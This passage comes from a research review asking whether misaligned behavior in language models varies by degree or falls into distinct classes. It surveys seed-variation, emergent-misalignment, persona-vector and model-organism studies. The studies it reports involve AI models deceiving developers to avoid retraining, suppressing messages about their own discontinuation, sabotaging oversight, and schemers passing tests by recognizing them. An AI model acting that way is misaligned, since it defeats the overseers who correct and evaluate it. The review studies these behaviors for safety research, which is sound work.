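The check does not rule out other arrangements. Several classes spaced from mild to severe would fill the range and look continuous. Two classes whose members also differ in severity could overlap. A class with one or two members would barely affect the correlations, whatever its members were like. A schemer that recognized the scenarios as tests could score as well as an honest model, and then no analysis of these scores would find it.

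### A few extreme models

Sometimes a trait is weak in most models and strong in a few, so those few look like a class of their own. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) report an example in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, though it concerns style rather than misbehavior. They gathered 345,667 records of agents working on tasks such as software engineering and research, and sampled 27,803 of them from 80 models. After adjusting for the task and the software that ran the agent, they kept 79 features that were stable within a task, consistent across tasks and different between models. Factor analysis reduced these to six traits, such as how often an agent states a plan.

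One of the six factors, "absolutist", measures the use of negations and words like "always" and "never". A few models, including Gemini-3-Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B, score high on it, while most of the others are close to the average. These three come from different developers, so a shared company style does not explain the group. This factor was the smallest of the six and the least stable when Zhao and colleagues left out one kind of task at a time.

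Three outliers among 80 could be members of a class with a base rate of about 4% or, equally, the tail of a skewed dimension. The same ambiguity arises for misbehavior, and can arise even if the underlying tendency is not skewed.

Suppose 80 models differ in their tendency to deceive developers in order to avoid retraining, and that this tendency follows an ordinary bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the test is a hard one to fail, with a location of 2 and a discrimination of 4 in the item response formula. These are the rates that the formula implies:

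| Position on the tendency | Deception rate on the test | Expected number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Under 2% | 67 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 2% to 12% | 7 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 12% to 50% | 4 |
| Above 2 | Over 50% | 2 |

The 80 models vary along a single smooth scale, but a researcher who gave each one 20 chances to deceive would see little or no deception from most of them and frequent deception from two. Those two are at the upper end of the scale, though someone who saw only these results would naturally conclude that they had something the others lacked.

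A more tempting test could help separate the two explanations. If the models differ only in degree, a test with a location of 0 would spread the same 80 models over the whole range of rates, and their order should match their order on other tests of deception. If only two models have the relevant goal, the other 78 would lack that reason to deceive, and any differences among them should predict little else.

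However, a sufficiently tempting test may produce misbehavior for unrelated reasons. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, faced this problem when they studied 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one scenario, an AI assistant could suppress a message recommending its own discontinuation. The researchers typically saw no unsanctioned behavior in their first versions, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. But a model might do almost anything if researchers searched long enough for the right prompt, so misbehavior found this way may reflect a weakness in how the model handles unusual inputs.

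The researchers varied 12 features of each scenario independently and compared the rates of misbehavior, using more than 600,000 samples. If a threat to replace the model raises its rate of interference, that is better evidence of self-preservation than the rate alone. Six features, such as whether humans would review the model's actions, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. The other six, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant text, should matter less. The two sets explained behavior about equally well. This counts against the simple view that hidden strategists cause most of the observed misbehavior, although averaging across the 23 models could obscure a rare one.

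### Differences in pattern

Changing the scenario also helps test whether groups differ in amount or in kind, the second criterion of De Boeck, Wilson and Acton. When Järviniemi and colleagues pooled several models, they gave each its own baseline rate in each scenario but assumed that a given change multiplies the odds of misbehavior by the same factor for every model. A change that doubles the odds would raise a 1% rate to about 2% and a 33% rate to about 50%. Models that fit this assumption differ only in amount.

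The description did not perfectly fit models at different levels of capability. More capable models reacted more strongly to conflicts between their goals and those of humans, though individual models varied considerably. Because this sensitivity grows gradually with capability, the difference in pattern points to a second dimension rather than a separate class.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports sharper differences in a more artificial setting. Several AI models played simplified games about racing to develop AI, in which the risk of unsafe play varied. In the main comparison of five models, a statistical model that allowed each one to respond to risk differently fitted far better than one in which they differed only in their overall level of unsafe play. Two models could therefore play unsafely equally often overall but in different circumstances.

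A total score hides this kind of difference, and most taxometric tests miss it. But five models that each have a different pattern are not evidence of types. Such evidence would require the same few patterns to recur across many models, preferably from different developers.

### Attempts to sort models into classes

A few studies sort language models or their behavior into groups. For *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*, Li, Li and Wan (2025) asked 28 models how far they agreed with 640 statements about society, and condensed the answers into four scores for attitudes to hierarchy, equality, individualism and fate. They ran a Gaussian mixture analysis on nine of the models and found six "personas", such as "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and "Detached Analyst". They concluded that the models have distinct worldviews rather than merely different positions on ideological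 spectrums.

The analysis cannot support that conclusion. Three of the six personas contain a single model and the other three contain two each. The published formula gives each persona its own average and covariance matrix, so six personas require 89 parameters, but nine models with four scores each supply only 36 numbers. A cluster with one member also has no spread, so the likelihood can rise without limit as the estimated spread shrinks toward zero, unless the software prevents it.

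A further problem is that Li and colleagues chose the number of personas by the lowest BIC but considered only two to six. Because six was the maximum, BIC might have favored seven or eight if they had been included. The analysis also could not have found that the nine models belong to a single population, because it did not test a one-persona option. The published scores leave that possibility open. Scores for equality and fatalism correlate at 0.89 across the nine models, which suggests that much of the variation lies along one line.

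Even a sound version of this study would measure attitudes rather than misbehavior, and a model's questionnaire answers may not predict its behavior well. Zhao and colleagues found an average absolute correlation of only 0.11 between their six behavioral traits and the models' self-reported personality.

*Humans Are More Diverse* also sorts play in its racing games into four archetypes. One model, GPT-5.4-nano, appears in all four, so the archetypes describe ways of playing rather than kinds of model. The unit of analysis is therefore closer to a single conversation than to a model. According to the study, being near the center of a cluster indicates only resemblance and does not show that the same mechanism is at work.

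### Too few models, too closely related

Could someone run a proper taxometric test on the existing data? The main obstacle is the number of models. The usual minimum is 300 cases in total and 50 in the suspected taxon. If a class of dangerous models made up 5% of released models, a survey of 24 would contain about one member, and would have a 29% chance of containing none. These are the expected numbers for each survey:

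| Survey | Models | Members at a 5% base rate | Members at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (mixture analysis) | 9 | 0–1 | 2 |
| Petrova and Burden | 24 | 1 | 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 80 | 4 | 16 |
| Stewart and colleagues | 81 | 4 | 16 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (factor analysis) | 134 | 7 | 27 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (all models) | 192 | 10 | 38 |

Even the largest survey would include 50 members of the class only if the class made up more than a quarter of all models. Class and factor mixture models have no fixed minimum number of members, but Lubke and Neale's simulations suggest that they too would often fail with so few.

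Models from the same developer are also not independent cases. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) tested 18 models from six developers on short passages with a blank to fill in. The five options for each blank ran from one end of a scale to the other, and on 14 scales one end was a defect, such as flattery or overconfidence. The five developers with complete data ranked in much the same order from scale to scale. Anthropic's models came first or second on 13 of the 14, and Meta's came last on 10.

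Averages like these can depend on very few models. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounts for much of Meta's position. On the scale for giving weak and strong positions equal weight, Meta had the worst average in the study, but a larger Meta model did better than any of Anthropic's. Bosnjakovic found about as much variation within developers as between them.

This dependence reduces the effective sample size. If models from the same developer have a correlation of about 0.4, as Bosnjakovic's figures roughly imply, then Petrova and Burden's 24 models provide about as much information as 13 independent ones, by the standard formula for clustered samples. Dependence can also create the appearance of a class, because an analysis that ignored developers could easily mistake two companies' models for two classes. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models that had the same overall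 refusal score and found 13 HarmBench prompts on which the two groups still answered differently. When they matched the models separately on direct, embedded and copyright requests, only one such prompt remained.

Many of the available indicators are also poorly suited to telling types from degrees. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time on a benchmark of 1,000 prompts written by human attackers. An item response model spreads these models over almost five units of "safety ability", but nearly all of that range lies between safe-answer rates of 95.7% and 99.9%, a difference of only 42 answers. Scores bunched this tightly at one end have a skew that can be mistaken for a taxon.

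This problem affects Petrova and Burden's scores less severely, because most of their behaviors vary widely between models. But the scores exceed the limit of 0.30 on within-group correlation. Removing one or two members of a rare class would hardly change the average correlation of 0.54, so the correlation among the remaining models would still be well above the limit.

A test for a class that makes up 5% of models would need a sample of about 1,000 models to include 50 members, and more if many of the models were closely related. Developers do not release that many distinct models, and adding lightly modified copies of existing ones would mostly count the same cases again. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues expect samples about the size of theirs to remain typical for some time.

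## What happens when the same training is repeated with different random seeds

Developers release too few distinct models for a good test of types, but a laboratory can create its own population of models by repeating one training procedure. It keeps the data, architecture and settings fixed and changes only the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order of the examples. The runs are independent cases, and any groups that appear among them cannot be due to differences between companies or methods. This is practical with small networks, since some of the runs described below take only a few hours on a single graphics processor. However, the results show only what one training procedure can produce.

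### High and low clusters

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated training on four tasks to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as language models grow. In one task, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied the networks' size by changing either the number of layers or their width, and trained 200 networks at each size.

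All of the smallest networks failed on the longer numbers. Successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had three layers. At many sizes from then on, the runs split into a low-accuracy cluster and a high-accuracy cluster. As size increased, the share of runs in the high-accuracy cluster grew gradually, and so did the accuracy of the successful runs.

An average hides this pattern. Suppose 40% of runs at one size score 90% and the rest score 5%. The average is 39%, a score that no run achieved. If the share scoring 90% rises to 60% at the next size, the average rises to 56%, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90%. A researcher who trained one network at each size could see either a sudden breakthrough or no progress, depending on the seeds.

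A second task, counting from one number to another, had 250 runs at each network size. As the networks became wider, average accuracy fell and then recovered, but accuracy kept improving among runs that got more than half of the answers right. The average fell because a smaller share of runs reached that level.

For a more realistic test, Zhao, Qin and colleagues took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small released language model, and replaced its last layers with random values. They then continued training it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near 0% because the models did not answer in the required format. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, every run scored around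 or above 25%. A model three times as large consistently reached that level when exam questions made up only 10% of the data.

### Whether the scoring creates the clusters

The addition test counts an answer as correct only if every digit is right, so networks whose digit accuracy varies smoothly over a narrow range could seem to fall into two groups, those that can add and those that can't. If errors on each digit are independent, a network that gets 90% of digits right will get only 1.5% of 40-digit answers right. At 99% per digit it will get 67% right, and at 99.9% it will get 96% right.

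Zhao, Qin and colleagues checked for this by rescoring the networks with a continuous measure. The loss on a digit is high when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. For each problem, they took the highest loss on any digit, then averaged these values across problems. The addition runs still formed clusters, although the low cluster in the counting task became more diffuse.

Hartigan's dip test measures how far a distribution is from the closest one with a single hump. In the runs with 10% exam data, the distribution of loss on the exam questions differed significantly from a single-humped one (p < 0.001). The ordinary training loss of the same kind of model had one smooth hump, so the clusters were specific to the exam.

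These checks make it unlikely that the all-or-nothing scoring alone produced the clusters. They are weaker evidence for a taxon, because a continuous score can also change steeply in response to something that varies smoothly, as deception rates do in the item response model. Knowing what runs in one cluster do differently from runs in the other would help, and experiments on language and grammar, which began several years earlier, provide some of that information.

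### Runs that learn different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer. On ordinary test questions, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

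Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the nurse called the pilot" does not imply "the pilot called the nurse", but a model that relies only on shared words will label it as implied. Many runs must have fallen between the extremes rather than splitting neatly into two groups, because the average was 19% and the standard deviation was only 17 points. With that average, the standard deviation would have been about 30 points if every run had scored either 0% or 66%.

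Small differences between runs can come from the particular questions in the test set. The 2023 paper *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on another task and found a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but estimated that it would be only 0.21 points with unlimited test questions. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between the runs.

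Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups in the weights of McCoy's models. They blended the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, in different proportions α and measured the loss L of each blend on ordinary test questions. The height of the barrier between the models is the largest value of

L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

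A high barrier means that some blend performs much worse than the two originals. Barriers were low among models that handled the swapped sentences well and among models that handled them badly, but high between the two groups. Juneja and colleagues concluded that the models occupied separate "basins", or regions of low loss, one for models that used some sentence structure and one for models that relied on unordered words. On a second task, runs near the center of a basin moved further in as training continued, although some near the boundary drifted across.

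Behavior still varied within the basins. In the better group, models closer to the boundary behaved slightly more like models in the other group. This is consistent with classes whose members differ in severity.

The clearest split comes from a task in which researchers knew both possible rules in advance. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that doesn't bite does bark", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Does the dog that doesn't bite bark?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Doesn't the dog that bite does bark?" Both rules gave the same answer for every question in the training data.

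Qin and colleagues trained models with 50 seeds for each mixture of training data, and every run answered the ordinary questions perfectly. Every run that had become stable scored either 0% or 100% on sentences that distinguished the rules. Other runs kept switching between the rules, and their accuracy rose and fell as training continued. They measured this instability as the average change in accuracy between consecutive saved versions of the model. The results formed two clear clusters only when they excluded the unstable runs, and excluding those runs removes much of the middle of the distribution.

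Zhao, Qin and colleagues later repeated the task with 80 seeds and twice as many training steps. When 90% of the supporting sentences favored the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, and the dip test confirmed the split. Three-layer networks formed a single group around 70%. Types therefore appeared in the larger networks on this task, whereas they disappeared in a larger model on the exam task. A plausible reason is that training on the exam rewarded only one kind of answer, while both grammar rules gave correct answers to all the training questions.

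There can also be more than two types. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 networks to judge strings of parentheses. As expected, some counted the parentheses and others checked whether they were properly nested, but a third group judged unfamiliar strings by their first symbol alone. The researchers described rule-following as "a categorical phenomenon, not a continuum". But the networks came from 18 settings with 15 runs each, and those with one layer never learned the nesting rule, so some of the clustering reflects differences in design rather than chance.

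### Why competition could produce classes of goals

The proposed explanation for these clusters is that two rules compete to reduce the same training error, and one happens to become stronger early in training. As that rule grows stronger, the network makes fewer mistakes, which leaves less error to strengthen the other rule. Limited capacity can add to the effect, because a small network may not have room for both.

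An early lead is not enough by itself to create types. Let a and b be the strengths of two rules, and suppose the error disappears when a + b reaches 1. If each rule grows in proportion to its current strength, a 60–40 lead remains 60–40, and smooth variation at the start gives smooth variation at the end. But suppose stronger rules grow disproportionately fast:

da/dt = a²(1 − a − b)
db/dt = b²(1 − a − b)

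Strengths of 0.06 and 0.04 then grow to about 0.89 and 0.11. If the combined strength still started at 0.10 but the first rule's share ranged evenly from 30% to 70% across runs, half of the runs would finish with one rule at 89% or more. This toy model shows how training could turn a continuous range of starting points into two groups with few cases between them.

The same could happen with goals. In Carlsmith's example, collecting gold coins and collecting any gold object earn the same reward in training, so an early accident could determine which goal a model ends up with. An accident could also determine whether a model ends up with a goal of being honest or of appearing honest, if graders could not tell the difference.

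The variety of the training data matters too. When Qin and colleagues used fewer than five sentence structures, models memorized them. With five to twenty, many runs were unstable, and with at least fifty, runs reliably adopted a general rule. This agrees with Mallen and Shlegeris's expectation that varied training would replace narrow habits with general motivations. But in these experiments the data strongly favored one rule, so nearly all runs adopted it. For runs to fall into types, the data must also favor the competing rules about equally.

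### Goals in simple agents

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested whether the random seed affects which goal an agent learns. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the seed, then gave them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Most could still navigate well, but many usually went to the line while others usually went to the gem.

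The difference came mainly from how the agents detected the line. Computers represent yellow as red plus green, so an agent could learn to look for either color. On a plain black background, agents choosing between a red line and a green line split roughly evenly, but many had no strong preference, probably because they had learned to use both colors. Training with two equally good cues therefore produced mixtures as well as pure types.

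In another set of 512 agents, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that similar outliers could exist among advanced AI models. But they looked for unusual agents in 11 different tests, so they were likely to find some even if preferences varied smoothly.

Another maze experiment supports a description by degree. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents on different goals or sequences of goals, then gave each object a score, s, for each agent. The probability of choosing object A over object B was

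P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

In about 90% of new pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Agents also learned much less from a new feature of a goal when they already valued another of its features, as the competition account predicts. The experiment trained only one agent on each sequence of goals, so it could not show whether repeated runs would cluster.

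### The missing study of misaligned behavior

All of the clear clusters concern small models and narrow skills. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have reported how deception, sabotage or another misaligned behavior varies over dozens of otherwise identical training runs. In the closest work, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 150 small models the same safety training and attributed about half of the variation in their refusal rates to differences between runs. However, they had only three pretraining runs for each dataset.

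Other studies use a handful of seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five runs in each condition and found that, in the most extreme case, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. This range is modest and shows no sign of separate groups, but five runs are too few to detect them reliably. If 10% of runs produced a distinct class of model, five runs would have only a 41% chance of including at least one such model.

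The same limitation affects research on emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For one type of training data, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 4.3%, 1.8% and 2.8% for three seeds, with heavily overlapping intervals. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used two seeds for 11 of its 12 models. In three of the 11, misalignment was statistically significant with one seed but not the other. Those runs may differ only in degree, since a modest difference can move a result across the significance threshold. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested 104 combinations of model and dataset, with only one seed each.

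*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) offers weak evidence against types. It varied the learning schedule to see whether training would settle into different solutions, and found no meaningful alternatives. The degree of misalignment mostly followed how well the model had learned the training data. However, the runs may still have reached different solutions that all produced misalignment, and varying the schedule is not the same as training with many different seeds.

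Researchers commonly ask an AI judge to rate each answer and count those beyond a cutoff as misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) moved this cutoff from 50 to 90, which changed the misalignment rates but not the overall pattern before and after fine-tuning. These results were averages over three runs, so they don't show whether a cutoff could create or conceal groups among individual runs. A larger study of types would therefore have to publish the judge's original ratings for every run.

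By the usual taxometric standards, detecting a class that makes up 10% of runs would take about 500 runs and several different measures of misbehavior. Maze experiments have reached that number, and fine-tuning a small language model 500 times is feasible, but repeating the full training of a leading model 500 times is not. Findings from small models may not apply to leading ones, because the grammar and exam results show that clusters can appear or disappear as models grow.

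## Experiments that make a model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also lets researchers choose which bad behavior a model learns. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code that had security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced broad misalignment by training a copy of GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user asked for ten ideas for making money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

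Researchers usually count a coherent answer as misaligned if an AI judge scores it below 30 out of 100 for alignment. Betley and colleagues' best-known misalignment rate, 20%, comes from eight questions that they selected afterward because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* points out. As a control, Betley and colleagues trained the model on secure code, and it did not become misaligned, so the change was caused by the flaws in the insecure code rather than by training on code in general.

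Even when 20% of a model's answers are harmful, a single conversation may not reveal which kind of model it is. Some evidence suggests that a single model switches character from one conversation to the next. Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes took on another persona, such as a "bad boy".

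### Sudden or gradual change

Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) simplified the fine-tuning so that they could follow it inside the model. Their smallest setup, a rank-1 adapter, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two lists of numbers:

W′ = W + s·b·aᵀ

The list a determines which inputs activate the change, b is the direction in which it pushes the model's internal activity, and s sets the size of the change. According to *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026), the direction for misalignment formed within a narrow window of training steps across model families and sizes. Researchers call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

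One sign of such a transition is that the adapter changes course. If v(t) is one of the adapter's lists at step t, this quantity measures the turn:

cos(v(t + 5) − v(t), v(t − 5) − v(t))

It is −1 when the list keeps moving in a straight line and +1 when it reverses.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, using risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, and the adapter turned sharply around step 200, but the model's behavior did not change at that point. When training continued with safe advice and then risky advice again, the measure of this turning rose and fell many times, whether the model was getting better or worse.

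Rao and colleagues found that about 40 examples of safe advice were enough to stop most of a model's misaligned answers, and that a second round of risky advice did not bring them back. They first took this as a lasting effect of the safe advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. The difference in length therefore explains why the model seemed to resist the second round, but not why it became misaligned in the first place. The result weakens the case for a general phase transition, but the study used one base model and mainly one dataset, so it does not rule out a transition in Turner and colleagues' models.

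Julian Arnold and Niels Lörch (2025) used several order parameters to break down the overall change in a model's answers. In physics, an order parameter is a number that distinguishes two phases, as magnetization does for a magnet above and below its critical temperature. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that they found alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A sudden change in how a model writes is therefore not good evidence of a sudden change in its disposition to cause harm.

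*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that misalignment appears after a model has learned most of the task it is being trained on. It compared models trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code, using 240 unfinished sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". In one run of the large model DeepSeek-V3.1, the two versions scored about the same until step 8 of 40, when the model had learned 93% of the coding task. The insecure version then deteriorated sharply.

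The study saved the models only every five steps, and each step used 128 examples, so a "sharp" fall could be a gradual one spread over 640 examples. For most of the other runs, the published onset is the point at which the difference became statistically significant, which a slow, steady decline would also reach eventually.

The finished models don't divide neatly into affected and unaffected either. The study's ten final differences between the secure and insecure versions, on a scale from 0 to 10, are 0.34, 0.99, 1.00, 1.02, 1.21, 1.34, 2.06, 2.29, 3.06 and 4.42. However, the models differ greatly in size, and larger ones tended to become more misaligned, so these figures provide little evidence of how repeated runs of one model would vary.

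*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* provides better evidence for gradual change. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the training loss fell, with some fluctuations. This is consistent with the reports of sudden change, because if the loss drops within a few steps, misalignment can rise abruptly over time and still follow the loss smoothly.

The study also trained models on real chemistry answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some.

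How fast one model changes during training doesn't determine how finished models differ. Suppose a model becomes misaligned over 20 steps of a 400-step run. If researchers stopped many runs at random steps, about 5% of the models would be partway through the change, and the rest would look like two types. If every run finished, all the models would be past the change but could still differ widely in severity.

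### A signal below the behavioral threshold

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad examples in a training set fixed at 6,000 examples. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or when 75% of the code was insecure.

They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found ten features out of 2.1 million that strongly affected misalignment. The most important one is usually active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though misalignment on the behavioral test was still 0%.

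A dimension with a threshold would produce this pattern. Suppose a model's tendency toward misalignment starts at zero and rises by one unit for every 10% of bad data, and the test has a location of 10 and a discrimination of 1 in the item response formula. The rate of misaligned answers would be under 0.01% with 5% bad data, about 0.7% with 50% and about 8% with 75%. The tendency would rise steadily, but anyone who looked only at the answers would see almost no misalignment at first and then a fairly quick increase.

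The test may also measure the wrong behavior. Wang and colleagues trained one model to cheat on real coding problems. It scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but the toxic persona feature was more active than before, and the model deceived people and sabotaged oversight more often. A score of 0% can come from a tendency that is too weak to show, one that appears in behavior the test doesn't cover, or one that appears only in response to a trigger.

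### Different training sets, different profiles

Wang and colleagues also profiled each of their models by testing it on several categories of misbehavior. They had written the bad advice with either obvious errors that were almost cartoonish, such as telling people never to see a doctor, or subtle errors that sounded technical and plausible.

Models trained on subtle errors were slightly more misaligned overall than models trained on obvious errors, but they were less likely to recommend something illegal. If misalignment varied along a single scale, the more misaligned group should do worse in every category. This pattern looks like a difference of quality by De Boeck, Wilson and Acton's second criterion, though part of the difference may come from the scoring. The judge counted absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of these answers, so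 their measured rate of misalignment may be too low.

Models trained on insecure code had the most unusual profile. They were less misaligned in every category, which could just mean that they were lower on the same scale. But when Wang and colleagues read the answers, they noticed that the code models talked more about wanting control or violating privacy, while the advice models more often gave users harmful advice.

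Classifying the models by their internal features was no simpler. Turning up the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while turning up a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. No trained model's profile matched the effect of any single feature, and each model seemed to combine several features in its own proportions.

This counts against a single dimension, but it is weak evidence for types. The groups correspond to the ways researchers produced the data, and nothing shows a gap between them. Training models on blends of subtle and obvious errors would be more informative. If an equal blend gave a profile halfway between the two, the profiles would be regions of a space with several dimensions.

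The original model also affects which questions draw harmful answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* compared the harmlessness scores of fine-tuned models with those of the corresponding pretrained models on 1,414 ordinary user questions and found an average correlation of 0.30. Some questions are therefore riskier whatever the fine-tuning data, but the data still account for much of the pattern.

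Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, asked models about themselves as well as testing them. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then retrained them on correct examples of the same kind. Harmfulness is based on each model's worst answer out of ten to every prompt. Intentions are the share of harmful options it chose in hypothetical scenarios. All three measures run from 0 to 1:

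| Training | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The original models had a harmfulness score of 0.07 and never chose a harmful option. Across all 15 models, the rank correlations between the three measures ranged from 0.79 to 0.90. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that the measures reflect a single underlying state.

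The averages only partly support that. The retrained trivia models were about as harmful as the insecure code models, but they expressed harmful intentions half as often and rated themselves much lower. Retraining seems to have changed what the models said about themselves more than what they did. With three models in each row, the differences in order could be due to chance, but they are a reason not to use self-ratings in place of measures of behavior.

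Psychology offers candidate types in the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency toward calculated manipulation). In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) used personality questionnaires as training data. A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw in order to study it. For each trait, the training examples answered every questionnaire item with the extreme response that indicated more of the trait. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. Including versions that combined the traits and versions trained in the opposite direction, the researchers produced 56 models from seven base models.

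The effects of the training carried over to questions that were not in the training data. In dilemmas where causing harm had no good justification, the original models endorsed it 22% of the time, the narcissistic models 40% and the Machiavellian models 54%. The narcissistic models told the most self-serving lies, however. With three chances to lie, they lied 1.62 times on average, compared with 1.43 times for the Machiavellian models and 1.03 times for the original models.

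If both results held up, the two groups would differ in pattern. But the difference in the number of lies, 0.19, is only about one standard error, even if every test run counts as an independent case. All the dark models, whichever trait they had learned, also scored highest on Machiavellianism. Lulla and colleagues suggest Machiavellianism may be a default strategy for language models. A simpler explanation for at least part of this result is that the original models already scored highest on that trait.

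The experiment shows that three differently named traits produce largely the same change, with weaker signs of differences between them. It could not have shown whether dark and ordinary models form separate classes, because it used only the most extreme answers to every questionnaire. Any gap between the groups may therefore come from the design, as can happen when psychologists combine patients and healthy volunteers in one sample.

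### Directions that researchers can turn up or down

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers can find such a direction by comparing the model's activity when instructions tell it to show a trait with its activity when they tell it to do the opposite. They can then strengthen or weaken the trait by adding a multiple of that direction:

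h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the trait's direction and α is how far to push the activity along v. Because α can take any value, researchers can adjust the trait by degrees. Wang and colleagues did the same with their features. GPT-4o gave more misaligned answers as they pushed it harder toward the toxic persona, and pushing misaligned models the other way suppressed such answers.

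Steering shows which positions along the direction a model could occupy, but the dispute about types concerns where training leaves models, and steering does not show that trained models are spread evenly. If ten models trained on good data all sat near 0 and ten trained on bad data all sat near 8, researchers could push any of the twenty to 4, and it would probably behave like a moderately misaligned model. Training would still have produced two groups with nothing between them.

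A difference of degree can also be mistaken for a difference of type. In Wang and colleagues' main comparison, the change in the toxic persona feature separated aligned models from misaligned ones perfectly because the models had learned from data that was either all correct or all incorrect. Mixed datasets produced intermediate levels of activity.

Nghiem, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured where training does leave models. They found directions for seven traits (honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, flattery and confidence) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful and harmless data, and at regular intervals measured how far each had drifted along every direction:

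Δsₖ = (hₖ − h₀) · d

Here h₀ is the model's average internal activity before fine-tuning, hₖ is the average at checkpoint k, and d is the direction for one trait.

One axis through this seven-trait space accounted for 65.5% of the variance in drift in the first version of the paper and about 78% in a later version. Models that moved along it generally became less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. There are three reasons to doubt that this axis is a single dimension of misalignment, as it appears to be.

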